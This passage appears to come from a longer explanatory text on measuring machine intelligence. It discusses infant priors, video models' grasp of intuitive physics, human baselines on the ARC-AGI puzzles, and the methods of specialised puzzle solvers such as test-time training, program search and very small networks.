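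Whether the priors are innate or learned makes little difference to a test's fairness, because every human test-taker needs to have them and adults do either way. The question matters more for choosing between the compact-capacity and prior-skill views. If people learn the basic facts about objects in their first months, those months are part of the experience behind an adult's quick learning, and infants must have some way of learning these facts from a modest amount of data.

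### Video models that learn about objects

One way to find out whether object knowledge can be learned is to see whether a machine can learn it. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) did this with V-JEPA, a neural network from Meta, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. During training, V-JEPA receives videos with parts blanked out and has to predict the missing parts. It predicts an abstract representation of each missing part rather than the individual pixels, and it learns how to form these representations at the same time.

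To test it, Garrido and colleagues borrowed the infant method. V-JEPA received the beginning of a clip and predicted a representation of what came next, and they used the size of its error as a measure of surprise. For each pair of clips, they checked whether the impossible one produced the larger error. It did 98 percent of the time on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes on which guessing would score 50, and 66 and 62 percent of the time on two other collections, GRASP and InfLevel. V-JEPA did well on tests of whether objects persist and keep their shape. It did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions or on solidity, the principle that the drawbridge violated.

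Garrido and colleagues concluded that understanding intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge. They also found that 128 hours of video were enough for more than 70 percent accuracy on every IntPhys property they considered. They kept total training fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so although 128 hours sounds like less experience than an infant has, the model must have gone through them about 2,000 times. In Chollet's terms this is an efficient use of data, since repetition adds no information once a learner has absorbed it, but it is far from how an infant learns.

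The high score also did not carry over to a harder test. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses realistic scenes with natural lighting, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Each scene has four versions in two pairs, and an outcome that is possible in one pair is impossible in the other. For instance, a ball may roll straight on if its path is clear but not if a brick is in the way. A model therefore can't succeed by rating one kind of movement as less plausible in general. People got 96.4 percent right. The V-JEPA model that had scored 98.3 percent on the original IntPhys got 53.8, and the best model, its successor V-JEPA 2, got 57.5.

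Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, asked whether the type of video was the problem. They trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads. It scored 50 percent on IntPhys 2, the same as guessing, while V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than a million hours of mostly internet video, scored 52 percent. The recordings are only a small sample of what the children saw, and they leave out what the children did. Su and colleagues suggest that moving around and handling things may be part of how children learn physics.

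A low score on IntPhys 2 could also mean that prediction error is a poor measure of what a model has learned. Other researchers have therefore trained small classifiers, called probes, to pick out impossible events from a video model's internal representations. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes on a range of models scored about 55 to 68 percent on IntPhys 2. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), Punzo, Caselli and colleagues also found that models' representations contain much of the relevant information, but that models do not represent intuitive physics as a single, uniform capability.

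Like looking time, prediction error can rise for reasons unrelated to physics. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on clips of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In both settings, the model's average error was larger when the ball stopped than when it kept falling. This pattern fits physics over the gap, where a ball should not stop in mid-air, but not over the platform, where a ball should land rather than fall through a solid surface.

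In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) checked whether a model's error was concentrated at the place and time of the violation. For a model partway through training on video from infants' head cameras, the usual whole-video score and the score at the site of the violation disagreed on 28.7 percent of pairs. In some of these pairs, the model's error was correctly higher over the whole video containing the violation, but lower at the violation itself than at the normal event. The two scores agreed more often by the end of training.

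These results show that a general learning procedure can learn some of what core knowledge theory calls innate, at least in simple scenes. Nobody has yet shown that a machine can learn a child's robust understanding of objects from the kind of experience a child has. The failures could mean that the understanding is partly inherited, or that the models learn badly.

### A video game without familiar objects

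We can measure how much people rely on their priors, however they acquired them. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a simple platform game in which a character has to take a key to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then made versions that hid or changed something players would normally recognise, but kept the layout, goal and shortest route the same. For each version they recruited 120 people online who had not played any other version, and told them only to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible.

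| Version of the game | Average minutes | Average deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders require an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects and ladders appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Appearances mislead (spikes look like ice cream) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
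| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these visual cues hidden together | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

In the original game nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did, because nothing showed that one opened the other. With all the visual cues hidden, players moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Since the people who gave up were probably struggling more than the rest, the 20-minute average may understate how hard this version was.

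Even the 20-minute version kept normal gravity and controls. Dubey and colleagues changed gravity and controls separately, in versions with the ordinary pictures. Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the average time to about three minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys.

To check whether the altered games were just harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave similar versions of a smaller game to a reinforcement learning program that began with no knowledge of games. Hiding meanings, objects, or which surfaces one could stand on made no significant difference to the program. It took nearly twice as long only when things that worked alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the program's convolutional network, whose design includes a prior that similar-looking things are similar.

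People therefore slowed down by a factor of about eleven when they could no longer rely on their visual priors, much more than one would expect if they were using a mechanism that needs little domain knowledge. But part of the slowdown came from changes that made the priors harmful. For example, a player who assumes that distinct-looking things are worth visiting will waste time on decoy blocks. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues hid rewards in empty space and put a princess in plain view. People went straight to the princess, and reaching her ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

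People also remained much faster than the program. In the smaller game, they needed about 3,000 key presses with the familiar pictures and 6,500 without them, while the program needed about 4 million either way. Removing the pictures roughly doubled the human figure but still left a gap of about 600 to one. Better learning might explain that gap, but so might the players' remaining priors. They still knew about gravity, arrow keys and the fact that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues had great trouble finishing the game themselves when they hid the visual cues, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys together, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. This is an anecdote, but it suggests that a good part of human speed in games comes from knowing how games and the physical world usually work.

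Dubey and colleagues also noticed that the most useful priors appear earliest in infancy. Infants have some notion of objects by about two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise particular kinds of object much later. The effects on playing time follow roughly the same order. But this match rests on only a few priors, and hiding objects slowed players about as much as hiding similarity. Nor does it show that the priors are innate, since infants could learn some of them early, and people have to learn later ones such as the fact that keys open doors.

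### Core knowledge in the puzzles

The ARC design rules exclude many of the familiar cues that Dubey and colleagues' players lost when plain blocks replaced the objects. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, its games never use numerals, letters, recognisable pictures such as flowers or keys, or conventions such as green for "go". They may rely on objects, simple geometry, basic physics such as gravity and bouncing, and agents with goals. Arithmetic, which Chollet included in 2019, is not on this list.

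The two earlier tests use still pictures, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. Some possible rules need little beyond core knowledge, such as a shape sliding until it touches another or a colour filling a closed outline.

But even seeing the shapes can require abilities that young infants lack. *Gestalt relations and object perception* describes experiments that showed infants of three and five months two touching objects with different colours, textures and shapes. The infants treated them as two things when they moved separately, but as one when they stayed still or moved together. A young infant would therefore probably see a red shape touching a blue one in a still grid as a single object, while the puzzles often require solvers to separate shapes by colour. The games of ARC-AGI-3, where things can move, are in this respect closer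 to the object system that the infant studies describe.

Counting is another doubtful case. Wynn's experiments used only two or three dolls, and children have to learn to count high enough to follow a rule that depends on whether a shape has seven squares or eight. *ARC-AGI-3* also says that the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 involve "symbolic interpretation". A puzzle can include a key to its symbols, such as a small panel that pairs each shape with a colour, so that solvers don't need to know them in advance. But solvers still need the idea that one mark can stand for another, which most people have practised for years with writing and maps. More than 400 people without special training tried the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to make sure that humans could solve them. Presumably almost all of them had been to school, so their success can't show which puzzles a person could solve with core knowledge alone.

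## How the grid puzzles hold prior knowledge and practice fixed

Chollet published a test alongside his definition in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle, or task, gives the solver a few demonstrations, which are pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new input, and build the output from scratch, including its height and width. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues note in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) that there is no partial credit, so one wrong square makes the whole answer wrong.

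### Solving one puzzle

Moffitt gives the exact position of every shape in one of the training puzzles. Each of the puzzle's grids is 15 by 15 squares, with three pink rectangles on a cyan background. Some of the rectangles have a hole that shows the background.

The first demonstration has one rectangle with a hole and two without. In the output, a green border one square thick surrounds each rectangle, and the hole is yellow. Several rules fit this. Yellow might fill every hole, or only a hole in the largest rectangle, which here is the one with the hole. In the second demonstration, two rectangles of different sizes have holes and both holes turn yellow, so the rule can't depend on which rectangle is largest.

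All three rectangles in the test input have holes, which is not true of either demonstration. The solver has to draw three green borders and fill three holes with yellow. This changes 75 of the 225 squares, and the rest must stay the same. To find the rule, the solver has to see each rectangle as one object and distinguish the inside of a shape from the outside, but it doesn't need language or facts about the world.

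Chollet's collection contains 1,000 puzzles: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation, and 200 that he kept private. A puzzle has 3.3 demonstrations on average and usually one test input. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 squares, in up to ten colours. In 2019, solvers had three tries at each test input and learned only whether each try was right. A solver's score is the share of evaluation puzzles it solves.

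The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests and has cut the number of tries to two. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) lists two sets of 100 hidden puzzles, one private and one semi-private.

### What each design choice controls

The small number of demonstrations limits a solver's experience. Three demonstrations are too few to fill a lookup table like the one Chollet imagined for video games. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to some of them doesn't solve the rest. Chollet avoided generating most of the puzzles with a single program, because a developer could have reverse-engineered it and solved the puzzles without any general ability to learn.

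These controls limit practice on the test puzzle itself better than they limit practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, doing this for millions of puzzles. A hidden puzzle may then closely resemble several that the model has already practised, so the model has much less to learn from the demonstrations.

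Keeping puzzles private stops developers from solving the puzzles and writing the solutions into their programs. To test a commercial model, however, ARC Prize has to send the puzzles to a company's servers, where they could leak. It uses the semi-private set for these tests and keeps the private set for competition entries, which run without internet access.

Scores can leak information about private puzzles even if nobody sees them. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, estimate that competitions had given out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles by 2024. A team could use each score to learn whether its latest change had helped on those puzzles, and so gradually fit its program to them.

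Chollet kept the list of priors for the puzzles close to core knowledge so that comparisons with people would be fair: objects, goals, numbers up to about ten, and basic geometry such as symmetry and rotation. The training puzzles cover these priors, so a program that starts without a notion of symmetry could learn it there. He did not expect practice on the training puzzles to help people with the evaluation puzzles, but he said this needed checking.

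The list limits only the knowledge a solver needs. A language model has far more knowledge than the list contains, and some of it may be about the puzzles themselves. Chollet's rule that such a system shouldn't take the test would exclude most of the models whose scores attract attention.

### Which parts of the definition the score covers

Of the terms in Chollet's formula, the puzzle score measures only skill directly.

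| Term in the definition | How the grid puzzles handle it |
|---|---|
| Skill | The solver must produce the exact output within the allowed tries |
| Experience | Every solver gets the same demonstrations, but nobody counts earlier practice on similar puzzles |
| Priors | Chollet lists what the puzzles require, but nobody measures what a solver has |
| Generalization difficulty | The designers try to make every puzzle new, but give no value for its difficulty |
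| Scope and value | The scope is grid puzzles, and each one counts equally |

Because the number of demonstrations is fixed, the score doesn't measure how many a solver needed. Someone who understood the rectangle puzzle after one demonstration gets the same mark as someone who needed both, and someone who would have needed a third may get nothing. The score is therefore a rather coarse measure of learning efficiency, even among solvers with the same background.

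In 2019 Chollet suggested a format that he called a more direct measure of intelligence as he defined it. The solver could ask for new inputs and get feedback on its answers until it was reliably right, and its score would depend on how much feedback it had needed. Neither of the grid tests works this way.

He also planned to estimate each puzzle's generalization difficulty from how well people do on it and to compare these estimates with approximations of his formula. A close match would have been some evidence that the formula reflects how difficult people find the puzzles.

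A high score could come from either a compact capacity to learn or skills the system already had. To tell which, researchers need to know how much prior knowledge and practice the system had, how it was trained, and how it does on less familiar tasks.

### How well people do on ARC-AGI-1

The early evidence that people can solve the puzzles came from very few participants. According to Chollet and colleagues, two people tried the original private puzzles, scored 97 and 98 percent, and together solved every one.

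In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested a much larger group of 1,729 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The study covered all 800 public puzzles. Most people received five randomly chosen puzzles, with three tries at each and no time limit. About ten to twelve people tried each puzzle.

| Tries allowed | Average on training puzzles | Average on public evaluation puzzles |
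|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% |

About a quarter of the people who started the evaluation puzzles did not finish their set. LeGris and colleagues therefore recalculated the three-try average twice, first assuming that these people would have failed every remaining puzzle and then that they would have solved them all. The results were 55.9 and 68.9 percent.

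Participants varied widely around these averages. On the evaluation puzzles, about a third of them solved everything they tried, while about a sixth solved nothing. But 790 of the 800 puzzles had at least one solver.

Participants received $10 regardless of accuracy, plus a possible $1 bonus. LeGris and colleagues warn that the averages reflect typical performance by internet workers at that rate of pay, not human ability in general. The two early testers' scores are closer to what a capable and motivated person can do, but two people are too few to show how common such scores are.

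### What ARC-AGI-2 made harder

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, partly because brute force worked on much of the first test. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved only about a fifth of the private puzzles, but Chollet and colleagues found that the entries together had solved 49 percent. Most of the successful entries searched through very large numbers of possible programs. ARC Prize removed the puzzles that these entries had solved from the new evaluation sets.

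The new puzzles keep the same format but tend to have larger grids, more objects and more ideas per puzzle. They also combine rules so that each is harder to find separately. In the rectangle puzzle, the green borders and the yellow fill don't affect each other, so a solver can work them out one at a time. In one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects in it, and fit each one into a hole of the same shape. In another, where each object goes depends on where the previous one went, so the solver can't place the last object without first placing all the others. In a third, the solver has to stack shapes on one side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline determines which side.

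These changes make the test a more demanding measure of learning, because a solver has to work out a longer rule from a similarly small number of demonstrations. The test also requires more memory and care, because the solver has to track many objects over several steps, so a person who understands the rule can still put one square in the wrong place.

ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training puzzles and three evaluation sets (public, semi-private and private) of 120 puzzles each. In the first test, the public evaluation puzzles were generally easier than the private ones, which made scores hard to compare. ARC-AGI-2's designers used human test results to match the three evaluation sets, so that people's average accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point between them. If a system does much better on the public set than on the other two, it or its developers probably prepared for the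 public puzzles.

### What "100 percent solvable" means

To find out which puzzles people could solve, ARC Prize brought 407 members of the public into a conference room for 90-minute sessions. It paid them $115 to $150 each, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at candidate puzzles, of which 62 percent succeeded. Their performance had no clear relationship with the experience they reported in programming, mathematics and puzzles. This is modest evidence that the puzzles don't depend on specialist knowledge, although people may not judge their own experience accurately.

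A candidate puzzle entered the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it within two tries. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), an average of about nine or ten people attempted each candidate. For the minority of puzzles with more than one test input, a person who solved just one of the inputs counted toward the two.

The claim that people can solve 100 percent of ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two testers solved each puzzle in the evaluation sets. This is true because the designers left out the puzzles that fewer than two testers solved. A puzzle can meet this standard even if most people fail it. If only one person in five can solve a puzzle, there is still a 56 percent chance that at least two of nine testers will solve it.

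In its launch announcement, ARC Prize (2025) put the average person's score on the semi-private set at 60 percent. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved an average of 66 percent of the test inputs they attempted, or 75 percent when results are grouped by puzzle. Their higher averages probably include easier training puzzles, so 60 percent is the better comparison for a model's score on the semi-private set.

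This average could underestimate what people can do. Looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, and people had reason to skip hard puzzles because their time was limited and they were paid for each success. They might have solved more puzzles if they'd had more time for each one.

The announcement also lists 64.2 percent as the average human score on ARC-AGI-1, in what it describes as a table of two-try scores. But that figure is LeGris and colleagues' result for three tries. Their two-try result was 60.2 percent, almost the same as the average on ARC-AGI-2. The similar averages don't show that the two tests are equally hard for people, because the ARC-AGI-2 testers had a stronger incentive to answer correctly, and the designers had already removed the puzzles that almost nobody could solve.

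Solving times are also hard to compare. *ARC-AGI-3* gives averages of about 30 seconds per puzzle for ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds for ARC-AGI-2. But LeGris and colleagues' participants took more than four minutes per try on the training puzzles and more than six on the evaluation puzzles, including time spent drawing their answers. The ARC-AGI-2 testers spent a median of 2.3 minutes on each test input they attempted.

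A model that scores 70 percent on ARC-AGI-2 has therefore done better than the average tester, even though it has failed many puzzles that some people can solve. Its score is not directly comparable with the human panel's 100 percent, because different members of the panel solved different puzzles, while the model has to attempt every puzzle alone.

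## How specialised solvers learn an unfamiliar puzzle

Since 2020, teams have entered contests with programs built to solve only these puzzles. In the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues gave each entry one graphics processor, no internet access, and less than 12 hours for 100 hidden puzzles, or about seven minutes per puzzle. A solver can therefore use only what its designers put into it beforehand and what it can work out from the demonstrations. The designs differ mainly in how much they rely on each.

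### Searching through hand-written operations

The winner of the 2020 contest, a programmer known as icecuber, solved 20 percent of the private puzzles by brute-force search. In this approach, a person first writes a set of operations on grids, called a domain-specific language, which might include finding the separate shapes, drawing a border around a shape, and filling a hole. The solver combines these operations into programs and runs each program on every demonstration input. If all the outputs are correct, it runs the program on the test input.

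In the puzzle with pink rectangles, a two-step program that draws green borders and fills every hole with yellow would pass every demonstration. A program that filled only the hole in the largest rectangle would pass the first demonstration but fail the second.

The search becomes impractical as rules get longer. With 100 operations to choose from, there are 10,000 two-step programs but a trillion six-step ones. The solver also fails if a puzzle needs an operation that the language lacks and cannot build from the others.

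The solver uses the demonstrations only to reject programs, so its skill comes from the operations, which a person chose with the puzzles in mind. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, list the 2020 winner's score on the public evaluation puzzles as 39 percent, but mark the comparison as unfair because its designer had looked at those puzzles. The winner scored about half that on the private puzzles, perhaps partly because those puzzles were harder.

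Later contestants improved mainly by writing better languages, and by 2024 the best single entry of this type had reached 40 percent. The skill of these programs came from priors, much as Deep Blue's did. This approach still stayed far ahead of neural networks for several years. Chollet and colleagues report that no deep learning entry scored above 1 percent in 2020, and that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, scored zero when given the public puzzles directly.

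### Language models that write the programs

A language model trained on a lot of code can write programs in an ordinary programming language, so nobody has to choose the operations in advance. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at Redwood Research, gave GPT-4o each puzzle's demonstrations and had it write 2,048 candidate Python programs, according to ARC Prize. His software ran the programs, had the model repair the most promising failures, and chose among the programs by how well they reproduced the demonstrations.

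This method solved 43 percent of the semi-private puzzles, while GPT-4o scored 5 percent when it had to answer directly in one try. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from making many guesses, checking them, and putting a good deal of work into the prompts. Making more guesses raises the score slowly, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that a method like Greenblatt's would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85 percent, nearly 50,000 times as many as it took to reach 43 percent.

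The method fails if none of the model's programs fits the demonstrations. It can also fail if a program fits every demonstration but gets the test input wrong. Li and colleagues found that about 9 percent of the fitting programs in their solver did this.

Other researchers have used earlier attempts to guide the search. Jeremy Berman's 2024 entry used an evolutionary search, in which the model revises the best candidates over several rounds, and scored 53.6 percent on the semi-private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version whose candidates are instructions in ordinary language rather than code. It also describes SOAR, a system by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer that trains a language model on records of its own searches. The model can improve at writing puzzle programs without hand-written operations or a collection of solved puzzles.

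In all these systems, the model's earlier training on code replaces the hand-written language used in 2020. This makes the solvers' priors much harder to assess than a list of 100 operations, because nobody can list what GPT-4o knows that is relevant to a grid puzzle.

### Training on the demonstrations

Unlike Greenblatt's method, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, test-time training adjusts them for each puzzle, using the puzzle's demonstrations as training data. The MindsAI team was the first to use it on the puzzles, in 2023, and got the highest score in the 2024 contest, 55.5 percent on the private set. The team could not win a prize because it chose not to publish its code.

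Two or three demonstrations are very little to train on. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) turn them into practice puzzles by holding back one at a time and treating it as the test. The rectangle puzzle would give two practice puzzles, each with a single demonstration. A model that saw only the first demonstration might fill just the hole in the largest rectangle, and training on the second would correct that mistake.

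The software also flips, rotates and recolours the practice puzzles, which can bring the total to 250. For each real puzzle, it trains a new adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model, on this material. The model then answers several transformed versions of the real puzzle. The software reverses the transformations and submits the two most common answers.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the parts of the method on 80 public puzzles, using a model with 1 billion weights. The model solved about six times as many puzzles with test-time training as without it. Leaving out the flips, rotations and recolourings cut the number solved by 55 percent, training on each demonstration in isolation cut it by 38 percent, and training one adapter on all the puzzles together cut it by 24 percent.

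The transformations therefore mattered most, though they add no new observations of the puzzle. They rely on the assumption that rotating the grids or swapping the colours leaves a rule essentially unchanged. A person supplied that assumption from their knowledge of how the puzzles work, so it is a prior in Chollet's terms.

Test-time training raised the score of a larger model, with 8 billion weights, from 18.3 to 47.1 percent on the full set of 400 public evaluation puzzles. The model had already trained on software-generated puzzles, so neither score measures what it could do with the demonstrations alone.

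Test-time training also helps outside grid puzzles, but less. Akyürek and colleagues tried it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks in text, with ten examples of each task. They used no transformations and no practice on similar tasks beforehand. The model's average score was 50.5 percent when it only had the examples in its input, and 57.8 percent with test-time training. How much the training helped depended heavily on the task. The gains were largest on tasks such as matching brackets, while accuracy at evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7 to 80.4 percent.

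### The 2024 winner

A team called the ARChitects won the 2024 prize by scoring 53.5 percent on the private puzzles. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) describes their solver, which starts from a language model with 8 billion weights. The team cut the model's vocabulary from more than 120,000 pieces of text to 64 symbols, so that each square of a grid is one symbol.

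They then trained it on RE-ARC, a set of programs by Michael Hodel that generate unlimited new examples of the 400 public training puzzles but add no new rules. The team avoided broader collections for the published version because some puzzles in them might closely resemble the evaluation puzzles, although Li and colleagues say the contest entry had benefited from their own synthetic data.

Franzen and colleagues tested the 8-billion-weight model and a smaller one, adding the parts of the method one at a time and measuring the share of public evaluation puzzles solved within two tries.

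| Version of the solver | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on RE-ARC only | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| Test-time training added | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| Answers from 16 transformed versions of each puzzle | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| Candidates scored on 16 further versions | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| Systematic search for candidates | 61.4% | 71.6% |

The search in the last row relies on the model writing an answer one square at a time, with a probability for each possible colour. The software follows every continuation but abandons a partly written grid once its total probability drops below 9 percent, so at most 11 complete answers can remain for each version of a puzzle.

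When the model writes an answer, it cannot go back to correct an early square, and it may assign a high probability to a wrong grid. To compensate, the scoring step transforms the puzzle and the candidate answer together in several ways, has the model calculate the answer's probability in each version, and multiplies these probabilities.

In an invented example, one candidate answer gets probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01 in three versions of a puzzle, and another gets 0.3 in each. The first has the higher average, but the second has the higher product, 0.027 against 0.0036. A wrong answer is less likely than a correct one to get a high probability in every version, and choosing by the product solved 71.6 percent of the puzzles, compared with 66.6 percent for the average.

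The solver did about as well on ConceptARC, a separate collection of puzzles in the same format, scoring 73.3 percent. Sudoku required much more preparation. After training the smaller model on the grid puzzles, Franzen and colleagues trained it on 128,000 Sudokus. They left out test-time training because the rules of Sudoku never change. The model then solved 53 percent of 1,000 new Sudokus.

People can learn the rules of Sudoku from a few sentences, but a solver that adapts to a new grid puzzle in under a minute needed an enormous amount of practice to become moderately good at the game. The comparison is a little unfair, since the solver had to write out the finished grid without any intermediate working, which would be hard for people too.

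### Writing a program or drawing the answer

Li and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model: writing a program (which they call induction) and producing the answer grid directly (transduction). They started both solvers from the same 8-billion-weight model and trained them on the same synthetic puzzles. Each solver failed most of the puzzles that the other solved. The pattern remained when they retrained the solvers from different random starting points, so it was not just chance. On ConceptARC, programs were better for counting, and direct prediction was better for judgments such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

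Writing programs and predicting answers directly are easy to combine, because software can check a program against the demonstrations. The combined solver writes up to 20,000 programs and predicts the answer directly if none of them fits. Programs alone solved 38 percent of the public evaluation puzzles, direct prediction with test-time training solved 43 percent, and the combination solved 56.75 percent.

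Test-time training can reduce the difference between solvers that predict the answer directly and solvers that write a program to produce it. In their own comparison, Akyürek and colleagues found that Li and colleagues' direct predictor solved 42.2 percent of the puzzles that the program writer solved, but 73.5 percent of them when they added their version of test-time training. Combined, the predictor and the program writer solved about 62 percent of the public puzzles and 47.5 percent of the semi-private ones.

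A reduced version of Li and colleagues' solver, which predicts answers directly, scored 18 percent on the private puzzles without test-time training. This contradicts what Chollet and colleagues wrote in their report on the 2024 contest, that no such solver had scored above 11 percent. Since 18 percent is only a third of the winning score, adapting to each puzzle clearly helps, but practice on synthetic puzzles gets a fixed model further than Chollet and colleagues thought.

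These solvers also tend to fail on different puzzles than people do. Li and colleagues sorted the public evaluation puzzles into five groups by human accuracy. Their solvers did better than people on the hardest group and worse on the easiest. A rule that is short in Python may be hard for a person to spot, and people immediately see some patterns that Python programs rarely describe. A solver can therefore match the average human score while relying on quite different priors.

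### What synthetic practice counts as

Li and colleagues built their training set from 160 hand-written programs, which they call seeds. Each seed has a description in English, a function that solves one of the public training puzzles, and a function that generates new inputs for that puzzle. Language models from OpenAI recombined the descriptions into new puzzles and wrote the code for them. The largest training set had 400,000 puzzles.

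The paper asks whether training on 400,000 puzzles is cheating on a test of learning from a few examples, and answers that the real training data are the 160 seeds. On this view, the puzzles are only a way of using computation to extract what the seeds already contain. This is partly right, since processing data cannot create much information about anything else. But the seeds were not the only source of information. A shared library provided code for jobs such as detecting symmetry and extracting objects, and the OpenAI models contributed what they had learned from their own training.

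One of Li and colleagues' experiments suggests that the language model's contribution was substantial. With 100 seeds and 100,000 synthetic puzzles, their combined solver scored 19.5 percent when a small model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the descriptions and 26.5 percent when the larger GPT-4 wrote them. Writing more seeds soon stopped helping, but generating more puzzles from them continued to help. Li and colleagues also concede that their solver doesn't get better at learning as it solves new puzzles, because its ability comes from knowledge that people encoded in the seeds.

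The winning entry of the 2025 contest combined test-time training with heavy use of synthetic practice puzzles. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, two NVIDIA researchers competing as NVARC, built it by extending the ARChitects' 2024 design. NVIDIA says they fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights. It solved 24.03 percent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at about $0.20 each.

The ARChitects came second with 16.53 percent. They had replaced their old model with one that fills in a masked grid and refines its answer repeatedly, so it can change its first guesses. They also adapted the new model to two-dimensional grids, which builds in another prior about the puzzles. MindsAI came third with 12.64 percent.

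Vahdati and colleagues report that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples, and see this as confirmation that reasoning "remains knowledge-bound". The result fits the prior-skill view well, since the solvers learned new puzzles quickly after practising many similar ones. It shows that this method depends on a lot of practice, but other methods may not.

### Very small networks

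Some entries contain no language model. One of these, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as the ARChitects' 2024 model. It builds on an earlier design called the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Chollet and colleagues report that TRM scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and they gave it first prize for papers in 2025.

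TRM keeps a draft answer and a separate working memory, both stored as lists of numbers. It updates the memory several times using the puzzle and the current draft, then uses the memory to revise the draft. It can repeat this up to 16 times, so later rounds can correct earlier mistakes. Reusing one small network many times lets it do a long calculation without storing many weights.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 weights. It has no training set. For each puzzle it starts a new network with random weights, trains it on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, and produces one answer. It scored 20 percent on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

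CompressARC relies on the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation is the one that encodes the data in the fewest bits. The total includes the bits for the explanation itself and for any corrections needed to reproduce the data exactly. For the rectangle puzzle, a short rule about borders and holes takes fewer bits than a list of every square's colour. Training adjusts the network to reduce an estimate of this total, and the compressed description then implies an answer for the missing grid.

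This is similar to finding the shortest programs in Chollet's formula, but it gradually adjusts weights instead of doing an impossible search. It can fail on the test for the same reason those programs can.

CompressARC is the best evidence from the contests for a compact capacity. Its weights contain nothing about puzzles before it is given one, so whatever it learns from experience comes from that single puzzle. It still solves a fifth of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, which shows that solving such puzzles does not always take a large store of knowledge from earlier training.

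The number of weights doesn't measure how much a system's designers helped it. The core of CompressARC is equivariant, meaning that certain changes to its input, such as a rotation, produce the matching change in its output. The ARChitects taught their model much the same thing with rotated practice puzzles, while Liao and Gu built it into the network's structure without adding any weights. A small network can therefore have strong priors about grids, just as a short list of well-chosen operations did in 2020.

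Both networks also did much worse on ARC-AGI-2. Vahdati and colleagues found that scores typically fell by a factor of two to three between the two tests, for every type of solver. TRM's score fell by a factor of more than five and CompressARC's by a factor of five, while people's average score was about the same on both. The exact ratios are uncertain, because a score of 4 percent on a 120-puzzle set means only about five solved puzzles. But the drops suggest that these networks are good at finding short rules and have more trouble when a puzzle combines several.

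High scores on coloured grids show that a compact system can learn some unfamiliar rules in a format its designers understood well, but they can't show that the same mechanism would work in other domains, however small the network is.

### The 2026 contests

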